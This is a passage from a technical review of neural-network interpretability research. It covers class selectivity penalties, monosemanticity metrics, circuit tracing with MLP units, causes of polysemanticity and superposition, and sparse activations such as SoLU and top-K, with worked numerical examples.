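loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean selectivity is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

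They trained 20 networks for each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a mild penalty on selectivity (α = −1) lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, but accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts. On CIFAR-10, a similar network called ResNet20 could lose about 95% of its selectivity with a 2-point drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and with a reward of α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet networks reached only about 25%.

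A network might reduce the penalty by spreading the same class information over mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixture of units and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, though not much in the last two convolutional layers. Adding a constant to a unit's activations also lowers the index. Class means of 0.8 and 0.2 give an index of 0.6, but adding 1 to all the unit's activations lowers it to 0.6/3 = 0.2, and the next layer can subtract the 1. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because when Leavitt and Morcos used a measure that ignores constant shifts and rotations to compare networks, penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another.

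These experiments are good evidence that image networks can do without much of their class selectivity. They provide less evidence about selectivity for features, because the penalty is small for units whose features occur in many classes.

If networks don't need class-selective units, it is unclear why they learn them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 networks through 90 passes (*epochs*) over ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few. Ablating selective units in these layers did more damage during those first epochs than later, but ablating random units did more damage throughout. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and ablating selective units did more damage than ablating random ones.

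Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the early and middle layers. Networks penalized from the start performed significantly worse, while those penalized only after the first epoch or later performed almost as well as ordinary networks. If the penalty ended after the first few epochs, the networks took more than 20 epochs to recover. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units help at the very beginning of training and that those in the finished network are mostly left over from that stage.

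However, the harm may come from the size of the penalty rather than the loss of selectivity. With α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, about as much as the classification loss of a network that guesses uniformly among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). The penalty could therefore compete with the main task early in training, when the network has learned almost nothing. With α = −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference.

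### Robustness, performance and three different measures

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether monosemantic units are good for a network. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these units make a network more robust. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels, then trained a simple classifier on its outputs. They compared the ordinary outputs with two alternatives that they call monosemantic: the units of a sparse autoencoder, and the outputs of a network trained to produce only non-negative values. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, when the classifier's training labels were correct, accuracy was 66.8% with the ordinary outputs, 66.1% with the autoencoder and 66.8% with the non-negative network. When 90% of the labels were wrong, the figures were 34.5%, 45.7% and 48.1%. The gains were much smaller when the images were noisy instead of the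 labels.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, using a toy model with two features, x₁ and x₂, and one unit. A monosemantic unit represents x₁, while a polysemantic one represents x₁ − x₂. With correct labels, the polysemantic unit separates the two classes better because it holds information about both features. Its advantage shrinks as the share of wrong labels grows, and from 25% onward the monosemantic unit does at least as well. The toy model isolates the effect of sharing a unit, but the image experiments don't, because the autoencoder and the non-negative network also produce sparser outputs, and sparsity alone might make it harder for a classifier to fit wrong labels. An experiment on fine-tuning a language model can't separate the two effects either, because it used the share of zero activations as a proxy for monosemanticity.

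In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested networks trained with their selectivity penalty on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Lower selectivity raised accuracy by as much as 4 points on corrupted Tiny ImageNet, but it also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause an error. Zhang and colleagues instead found that their monosemantic outputs did slightly better on corrupted images, at 32.5% and 33.6% compared with 31.7%. The results may conflict because the two experiments altered different parts of the network. Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity in all the layers before the output, while Zhang and colleagues compared only the final representation, where Ranadive and colleagues also found selective units to be useful.

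Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, go further and try to improve language models by suppressing monosemantic units during training. They start from evidence that such units become less prominent as models grow, and suggest that this decline contributes to the better performance of large models. They report that their method is effective in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. To choose which activations to suppress, they use a "Monosemanticity Score":

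φ(z) = (z − mean)² / variance

Here z is a unit's activation on one input, and the mean and variance are taken over many inputs. The score is high when an activation is far from the unit's usual value. It doesn't measure what the inputs have in common, so it can't identify a unit's meaning. Wang and colleagues tested the score on units that k-sparse probing had linked to a feature, such as Python code, and found higher scores on inputs with the feature than on others. This shows that units with a known meaning can produce high scores, but not that a high score implies a single meaning.

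One study sampled 1,000 units from each of six models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the units of larger models were less distinctive on features such as a text's language or programming language. But larger models might have units for narrower features that the study's labels did not cover.

The papers measure what looks like one property in three ways. Leavitt and Morcos use the class selectivity index. Zhang and colleagues use *semantic consistency*, the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. Wang and colleagues use their score for single activations. The table shows all three measures for invented units, tested on images from 100 equally common classes.

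| Unit | Class selectivity | Semantic consistency | Monosemanticity Score at its strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on images with a watermark (1% of every class), 0 on the rest | 0 | 1% | 99 |
| 3 on every image of one class, 1 on the rest | 0.5 | 1% | 99 |
| 10 on every image of one class, 0 on the rest | 1 | 100% | 99 |

The watermark unit has one clear meaning, but it gets the lowest possible score on the first two measures because watermarks are unrelated to the classes. The second unit has low semantic consistency because its activation is never 0, so every image counts as activating it. This may be why the ordinary outputs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a consistency of exactly 1.0%. The non-negative network scored 12.3%, still far below the score of units that respond to only one class.

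These papers therefore don't directly contradict each other. Sparser final outputs could help an image classifier cope with wrong labels, and suppressing extreme activations could also help a language model during training. Neither result shows how monosemanticity itself affects performance.

### Tracing circuits through ordinary units

Researchers who trace circuits in language models often replace the MLP's own units with those of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, because they assume the original units are too polysemantic to be useful. Arora and colleagues tested whether this replacement is necessary. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, with four sentence patterns, some of which put a distracting noun before the verb. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does" rather than "do", despite the plural "managers".

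For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects to estimate every unit's effect. Ablating each unit separately would be slow, so they used an approximation:

effect ≈ (activation on the original − activation on the other sentence) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs changes with the unit's activation. The researchers kept the units with the largest effects and measured the resulting circuit's faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

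Part of the apparent advantage of autoencoders came from how the gradient was calculated when choosing units. *Integrated Gradients*, a common method, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. With this method, circuits of MLP hidden units had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder units. *RelP* calculates the gradient once, treating the nonlinear parts of the model as constant multipliers. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, to avoid counting their product twice. Without the halving, multiplying each factor in 2 × 3 by its gradient would give a total of 6 + 6 = 12 instead of 6. With RelP, about 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as autoencoder circuits of the same size.

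Results were broadly similar in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, where hidden units were competitive with autoencoder units. The Llama comparison used only one family of autoencoders, and a better one might produce smaller circuits. The figure of 200 also makes the circuit sound simpler than it is. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the 1,000 most important units, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

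They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question they found 257 important units, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. All the groups except "state" changed the model's top answer, in ways that fit their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" unit could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

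These interventions show that ordinary units can have specific and predictable effects. But the researchers chose the 23 units by hand and left 234 important ones outside the labeled groups. Large or negative multipliers may also push the model into states it never normally enters.

The results weaken the claim that ordinary MLP units are unusable for tracing causes, but they do not show that the units are monosemantic. A unit that responds to plural nouns, chess notation and Portuguese would seem to respond only to plural nouns on the agreement task, because the task's sentences contain no chess notation or Portuguese. An auditor relying on this task would correctly predict that ablating the unit damages verb agreement, but would miss the damage to how the network processes chess notation and Portuguese.

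## Why unrelated features come to share a unit

A network may have more features to store than it has units, so some units must represent several. Two features may end up on the same unit by chance early in training and stay there, even when other units are free. Training may also merge features that often occur together in the data. More than one of these causes can apply to the same network, but they suggest different remedies.

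Some units appear to combine unrelated features only because the inputs share a word. A unit that responds to both riverbanks and savings banks, for example, may be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier research on polysemantic units did not check whether the inputs shared a word.

### More features than units

*Superposition* is the storage of more features than a layer has units, in directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features and then tries to recover it. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the compressed layer, and the layer's activations are

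h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. To recover that feature, the network computes ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a constant learned in training, called a bias. If only feature j is present, with strength 1, then wᵢ·h equals wᵢ·wⱼ, the overlap between the two directions. This false signal is called *interference*. It is zero for perpendicular directions, but two units have room for only two of those.

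Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider three features represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. The overlap (dot product) between any two directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, the signals along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are present, the signals are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. ReLU sets the −1 to 0, and the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel, and the layer has the same activity as it does for an empty input.

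Rare features can share a unit with little error because errors occur only when the features are present together. The simplest case has two features and one unit. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when present. If the network stores one feature and ignores the other, its average squared error is p. If it stores one as +1 and the other as −1, it fails only when both are present, because they cancel and it misses both. This happens with probability p², so the average squared error is 2p². For p = 0.01, the error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with sharing. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 1/2.

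Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. ReLU removes the negative interference. A bias of −0.31 would remove the rest, but it would also reduce a feature of strength 1 to 0.69 and erase any feature weaker than 0.31.

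If a layer represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must respond to several features. However, a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, even though the directions do not overlap and there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and by whether the features can be recovered, rather than by how single units respond.

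Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask which features will share. They measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, which they call its *capacity*:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions, which the total can never exceed. In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Very important features reach a capacity of 1 before the benefit of adding more falls to that level, and very unimportant ones get none.

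Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly which features share dimensions in a network that approximates a weighted sum of squared features with too few units. Let v be a feature's weight in that sum and λ a threshold that falls as the number of units rises. The feature gets its own dimension if v is above λ, shares dimensions with other features if v is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, and is not represented if v is lower. The quantity k is the feature's kurtosis, which is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally far from it. If k is 3 or less, no features share. For a feature that is +a or −a with total probability p and otherwise 0, k is 1/p, so such features can share only if they are nonzero on fewer than a third of inputs. If they are nonzero on 1% of inputs, k is 100, and those with v between about 0.02λ and λ share.

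Given this result, adding units may not reduce sharing. Suppose a network gains enough units to halve λ. Features with v between half the old threshold and the old threshold then get their own dimensions, but features with v between 0.01 and 0.02 of the old threshold, which the smaller network ignored, start to share. If there are many rare and unimportant features, the wider network could have more dedicated units and just as much sharing. Both models use invented, independent features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

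### Accidents at the start of training

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues showed that features can share units even when there are enough units for each to have its own. They trained a network to reproduce n features through m hidden units, where m was at least n. Each input contained exactly one feature. Training minimized both the reconstruction error and a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which encourages sparse activity.

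Each feature starts with small random weights to all the units. Reconstruction pushes a weight w away from zero at a rate of (1 − s)w, where s is the sum of that feature's squared weights. The penalty pulls the weight toward zero at a constant rate λ, which is not the threshold in the capacity model. If s is 0.9 and λ is 0.02, a weight of 0.3 grows because it gains 0.03 and loses 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 shrinks because it gains only 0.01 and loses the same amount. As s approaches 1, a weight must be larger to keep growing, so more weights shrink to zero. In the end the feature keeps a single weight, usually the one that was largest at the start.

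Without the sparsity penalty, rotating the hidden layer would leave the loss unchanged, so training would not favor placing each feature on a single unit. The penalty concentrates each feature on one unit, but it also causes features that overlap on a unit by chance at the start of training to keep sharing it.

Two features come to share a unit when both have their largest starting weights on it and those weights have opposite signs. One feature then makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output removes the negative signal, so sharing causes no error and nothing in training separates the two. If the signs match, each feature triggers the other's output, and the resulting error pushes one or both off the unit.

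In a layer of m units, two given features start on the same unit with opposite signs with probability 1/(2m). n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared units is about n²/(4m). With 256 features and 256 units, this gives 64 shared units, a quarter of the layer. With 4,096 units it still gives 4, although there are now 16 units for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks of these sizes and several in between, and the formula was fairly accurate. A layer would need about 16,000 units to bring the expected number for 256 features down to 1.

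The result depends on the assumption that no input contains two features. If two features with opposite signs occur together, they cancel and the network misses both, which creates pressure during training to separate them. One reader raised this objection and predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They had not measured how often features must occur together for the effect to disappear.

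The penalty is also uncommon in ordinary training. A later paper on the same idea, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the units can also lead to accidental sharing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related hypothesis that the redundancy encouraged by dropout leaves each unit with parts of many features.

### Features that occur together

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that mixing features can be the best response to the training data. They study sparse autoencoders, whose units are called *latents*, and assume that each activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present in the input. They then define three quantities:

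- The *rate*, R, is the average number of active latents.
- The *distortion*, D, is the average squared error of the reconstruction.
- The *polysemanticity*, P, is 1 minus a latent's largest squared cosine with any concept's direction, averaged over the latents. It is 0 if every latent lines up with one concept. A latent that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally contributes 0.5.

A stricter limit on any property of an autoencoder, including P, can only raise the lowest rate at which a given distortion is achievable, because fewer autoencoders satisfy the limit. Mencattini and colleagues get a stronger result for P by assuming that the concepts are perpendicular and that each latent stands for a simple sum of concepts. Under these assumptions, D + R equals the average number of concepts in an input for every autoencoder with P = 0. For example, if inputs have three concepts on average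 and two latents are active on average, the distortion must be 1. A latent that stands for two concepts can lower D + R, because it reconstructs both while adding only 1 to the rate.

Suppose that an autoencoder has only two latents for three concepts, "France", "Paris" and "chess". Of 100 texts, 30 mention both France and Paris, 5 mention only France, 10 mention only Paris, 20 mention only chess, and the rest mention none of them. With one concept per latent, dropping chess causes the fewest errors, 20. If one latent stands for France and Paris together and the other for chess, the only errors are on the 15 texts that mention just one of the two places. Now suppose that France and Paris are as common as before but occur together in only 5 texts. The merged latent would then cause 65 errors, and dropping chess would be better.

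A third latent would solve the problem in this example unless the design allowed only one latent to be active at a time. Separate latents would then miss one concept in each of the 30 texts that mention both places. The incentive to share a latent depends on how often concepts occur together, not on how strongly they are correlated. Two independent concepts, each present in 80% of inputs, have zero correlation but occur together in 64% of inputs.

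This is consistent with the toy models of superposition, which describe a different kind of sharing. In superposition, the network keeps the features distinguishable and makes mistakes when they coincide, so sharing causes little error if they rarely do. A merged latent doesn't distinguish its concepts, and its mistakes come when they occur separately.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires changing the training data rather than the architecture or optimizer. Developers can still allow more active latents, but that raises the rate. In simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts cannot all be perpendicular, a stricter limit on polysemanticity also worsened both the rate and the distortion. These results do not show that the ordinary units of a language model follow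 the same rule.

They also used the trade-off to judge nine SAEBench metrics. They took pairs of trained autoencoders in which one had a lower rate and a lower distortion (or was equal on one of them), and expected that one to be more polysemantic. The table shows some of the results for autoencoders of the language model Gemma that keep a fixed number of latents active. A metric that ordered the pairs at random would get half of them wrong.

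| Metric | Pairs in the unexpected order | Rank correlation with the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 89% | −0.68 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge by suppressing latents) | 76% | −0.54 |
| Feature splitting (several latents dividing one concept) | 44% | +0.21 |
| Sparse probing | 35% | +0.19 |

Three other metrics were close to chance. For ReLU autoencoders, every metric except feature splitting tended to give the unexpected order. Mencattini and colleagues infer that none of these metrics clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that the resource-intensive automated interpretation score does worst.

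However, this inference is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns the best possible autoencoder within each limit, whereas the test compares autoencoders that people have actually trained. A badly trained autoencoder could use more latents, reconstruct less accurately and also be more polysemantic. A perfect metric would then rank the pair correctly, but that ranking would count as an error in the test.

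### Different units with the same loss

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested whether training choices alone can change how many units have a single meaning. They generated inputs from 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an input contained 8 features on average. A fixed random matrix compressed each input to 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the 512 original values, usually through a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. The features were therefore in superposition in the input, but the hidden layer had twice as many units as there were features.

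Monosemanticity was measured by presenting each feature alone and dividing a unit's strongest activation by the sum of its activations for all the features. A unit counted as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. This threshold is strict, since a unit with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another would get 1/1.01, or about 0.990, and fail.

Networks trained at higher learning rates, which make each update larger, reached the same loss as those trained at lower rates but had many more monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit and another five had two. At low rates, most of the polysemantic units responded to most of the features. This differs from the accidental pairs that Lecomte and colleagues describe, but in both cases polysemantic units formed without a shortage of units.

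The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, which keep a unit at zero unless its input is stronger than interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1. No unit was active at first, so the weights could not learn until a small decay had moved the biases close enough to zero for some units to activate. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before. A penalty on activations, like the one Lecomte and colleagues used, gave similar results at its best setting.

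Wider layers also had more monosemantic units, though the loss barely improved once there were more units than features. The networks that started with negative biases had a lower loss than those that did not when there were more than 512 units, but a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is a response to having too few units. Wide layers take more computation, and removing connections at random to reduce it raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better with the same amount of computation.

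Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic units. There were 65 at every learning rate with inputs of 64 numbers, and 33 and 130 with inputs of 32 and 128 numbers. Together, these units compute a linear correction to the network's confidence in its output. An auditor who listed only the monosemantic units would have a label for nearly every feature but miss this correction.

The method was less reliable outside the main setting. Monosemantic units became rarer as features became more common, and almost none remained when the average input had 128 features encoded in 64 numbers. On a harder task, computing the absolute value of the difference between two inputs, negative starting biases had to be combined with either a high learning rate or slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues also tried the competitive activation function from *Softmax Linear Units*, but it behaved so differently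 that they stopped without clear results. In all these experiments they knew the features and could give each one a unit, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's features.

### What each explanation implies for design

If features share units because the layer has too few, giving each feature its own unit would take roughly one unit for every feature that would lower the loss, including features the current network ignores. Making units compete can move some features onto single units, but it adds no units, so other features must then overlap elsewhere or disappear. This fits the suggestion in *Softmax Linear Units* that some features may pass through in small activations.

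If chance is the cause, adding units is an inefficient remedy, because doubling the width only halves the number of shared units. Changing the starting point or the course of training should be more efficient. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training further in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. They did not report trying it. Jermyn and colleagues found that negative biases make a better starting point, though they tested this only in toy networks.

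If co-occurrence is the cause, neither remedy is enough as long as training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. Developers would have to accept more active latents or higher reconstruction error, or find training data in which the features appear separately.

Which features share a unit is a clue to why they share it. A shortage of units favors sharing between features that rarely occur together, whereas the merging of co-occurring concepts favors sharing between those that often do. Chance should produce arbitrary pairs that change with the random initialization, but a shortage of units could also lead to different arrangements in different runs. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether anyone can distinguish the causes by examining only the trained network, and how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is avoidable.

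## Making units compete: sparse activations

The main ways to make units compete are an L1 penalty, a softmax and a top-K rule. All three discourage many units from being strongly active on the same input, but they affect the weaker activations differently.

### Three kinds of competition

An *L1 penalty* is the penalty on absolute activations that Lecomte and colleagues used, with its strength set by a constant λ:

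loss = task loss + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

Suppose a feature's direction has length 1. If it lies along one unit's axis, an input with the feature adds a penalty of λ. If it is spread equally over two units, each has an activation of 0.71 and the penalty is 1.41λ, so training favors the single unit. The units compete only during training, because on any given input one unit's activation doesn't depend on another's. Developers choose λ and find out afterwards how many units are active. A network can also lower the penalty without becoming sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the outgoing weights gives the same output with half the penalty, unless something limits the weights.

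A softmax makes competition part of the computation on each input. Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the unit's own weighted sum, x. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax, which depends on the weighted sums of all the units in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

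SoLU (softmax linear unit) multiplies each unit's weighted sum by a fraction. These fractions add up to 1, so one unit can have a large fraction only if the others have small ones.

A *top-K rule* keeps the K largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the rule to a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey and says the rule controls sparsity more precisely than an L1 penalty does. The table shows how each function changes a layer of four units.

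| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| GeLU | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| SoLU | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Top-K with K = 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

SoLU raises the ratio of A to B from 1.3 to 3.6 and reduces C to 0.03. The top-K rule leaves A and B unchanged and sets C to 0. This difference in C matters because a later step can enlarge 0.03 but not 0.

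SoLU also shrinks a feature spread over several units more than a feature on one unit. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is nearly as long, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A network that spreads its features over many units therefore loses most of their strength.

### The softmax linear unit study

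Elhage and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and SoLU transformers of various sizes, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Using SoLU alone hurt performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller would, and the loss was greater in larger models. With the extra LayerNorm, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary transformer 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Results on standard tests were also similar, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. The change slowed training by less than 1%.

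The blind test of interpretability used 660 units: 60 from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, it rose from 33% to 42%.

With 60 units per model, the difference at 64 layers is about five units. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −8 to 26 percentage points, which is consistent with both no gain and the full gain of the smaller models. The fall from 60% to 42% among SoLU units is harder to attribute to chance, because the 60% figure comes from four models. Elhage and colleagues suggest that units in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a reader is less likely to recognize in one or two minutes. They also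 consider it possible that something about very deep models weakens the effect.

The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain may come from rescaling rather than competition. This estimate is rough because it uses only 60 units from one model.

Some of the units they found look very specific. Three early-layer units responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. A middle-layer unit responded to numbers only when they counted people. In a one-layer model, they could also check a unit's meaning against its effects, because each MLP unit affects the output linearly, apart from the final rescaling. One unit that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, raised the scores of tokens that look like random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English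 words. This check gives better evidence than a list of strong activations, but it is only available for such small models.

### How LayerNorm restores suppressed features

Elhage and colleagues first added the LayerNorm in the hope of fixing problems with the scale of the activations. They later came to think that it helps at least partly by undoing what SoLU does. Leaving out two learned adjustments, LayerNorm computes

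LN(h) = (h − mean of h) / standard deviation of h

LayerNorm gives the same output for a weak pattern and a strong one with the same proportions, because multiplying every activation by the same positive number also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by that number.

A feature on one unit might produce the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), and a weaker one spread over two units might produce (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the largest activation in the first is about ten times that in the second. LayerNorm then gives (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), so the next layer receives two patterns of similar strength. But the evaluators saw the activations before LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature looks like noise.

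The softmax's denominator also makes no difference to what the model computes. It is the same for all units in the layer, so LayerNorm removes it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A network in which each unit computed x · exp(x) on its own would make the same predictions. The exponential still amplifies strong units relative to weak ones within one input. For the weighted sums (4, 1, 1, 0), x · exp(x) is about (218, 2.7, 2.7, 0), and the two weak units stay negligible next to the strong one after rescaling. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that the layer has two tiers of features. Features aligned with units dominate whenever they are present, and other features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present.

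Elhage and colleagues collected texts from the whole range of activations, before and after LayerNorm, to look for the second tier. One researcher took a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that meaning. Among weak activations, examples taken after LayerNorm were much more likely to be unrelated to that meaning than those taken before. The researcher knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm and sorted examples for only one unit, although the team had the same impression of others.

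The recovery in performance supports the same conclusion, since the models improved once spread-out features could get through again. This evidence is circumstantial, because LayerNorm may also simply make training easier. Barez and colleagues take the result to suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse.

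### Why sparse activity need not give selectivity

A top-K rule with K = 1 leaves no weak activations to restore. But the one active unit may still represent several features, because a language model can make better predictions with such a unit than with one that represents a single feature.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens has only one unit available for two equally common features, A and B, which are followed by different tokens. A and B are two features among a great many, so when the unit is inactive, the model can do no better than give every token a probability of 1/1,000. The training loss for language models is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

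If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has zero loss on A. Its loss on B is ln 1,000 = 6.91, for an average of 3.45. If the unit responds to both, the model gives each of the two tokens a probability of 1/2, and its loss is always ln 2 = 0.69. Sharing the unit gives a much lower average loss because reducing the probability of A's token from 1 to 1/2 raises the loss on A by far less than increasing the probability of B's token from 1/1,000 to 1/2 lowers the loss on B.

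Sharing is still better even when one feature is much more common than the other. If B makes up a fraction q of the cases, a unit that responds only to A has a loss of 6.91q. A shared unit, with probabilities adjusted to the frequencies, has a loss of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The A-only unit has the lower loss only when q is below about 0.0027, or about one case in 370.

Under squared error, the advantage disappears. The target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If A and B are equally common, a shared unit predicts 1/2 for both tokens and has an error of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. A unit for A alone has no error on A and an error of 1 on B if the model outputs zeros when the unit is inactive, which also averages 0.5. If A is more common than B, the dedicated unit has the lower error. At 75% to 25%, for example, its error is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for a shared unit.

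Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, make the argument with four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time. If the unit responds only to A, its being inactive rules out A, so the model can divide its prediction among the other three tokens. The average cross-entropy loss is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the unit responds to A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The difference is much smaller than in the example with 1,000 tokens, but the loss is still lower when two features share the unit. Under squared error, the two arrangements again tie, at 0.5.

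Bricken and colleagues turned to this example after trying several times to train models with sparse activity, including some in which only one unit could be active at a time. That limit ruled out superposition, but individual units could still be polysemantic. They concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. They give no numbers for these experiments, so it is hard to know how polysemantic the units were or how many units the models had.

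The argument depends on the number of units. With a second unit, A and B could each have their own, and the loss on both would be zero. The example shows that competition doesn't remove the incentive for features to share a unit when there are more useful features than units. It doesn't rule out mostly selective units in a very wide layer trained on simple text.

### Top-K in the residual stream

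In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied a top-K rule to the hidden state output by every layer except the last two. Their largest model has 24 layers and a hidden state of 2,048 units, of which 64 can be active for any token. They trained it on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text and introduced the rule gradually over the first fifth of training, because an abrupt start made learning harder.

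*Token entropy* measures a unit's selectivity, and is low when the unit's activation is concentrated on a few tokens of the vocabulary. In the layers with the rule, it stayed between about 6 and 7, compared with about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers of the ordinary models. It rose sharply in the last two layers of the sparse models, where the rule doesn't apply, which suggests that the rule keeps it low. A unit with low token entropy prefers certain tokens, but those tokens need not share a meaning.

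The rule made the model's predictions worse, raising perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among) from 9.33 to 11.63. On some of the six tests, the table shows a larger loss of accuracy than the few points Takahashi and colleagues describe.

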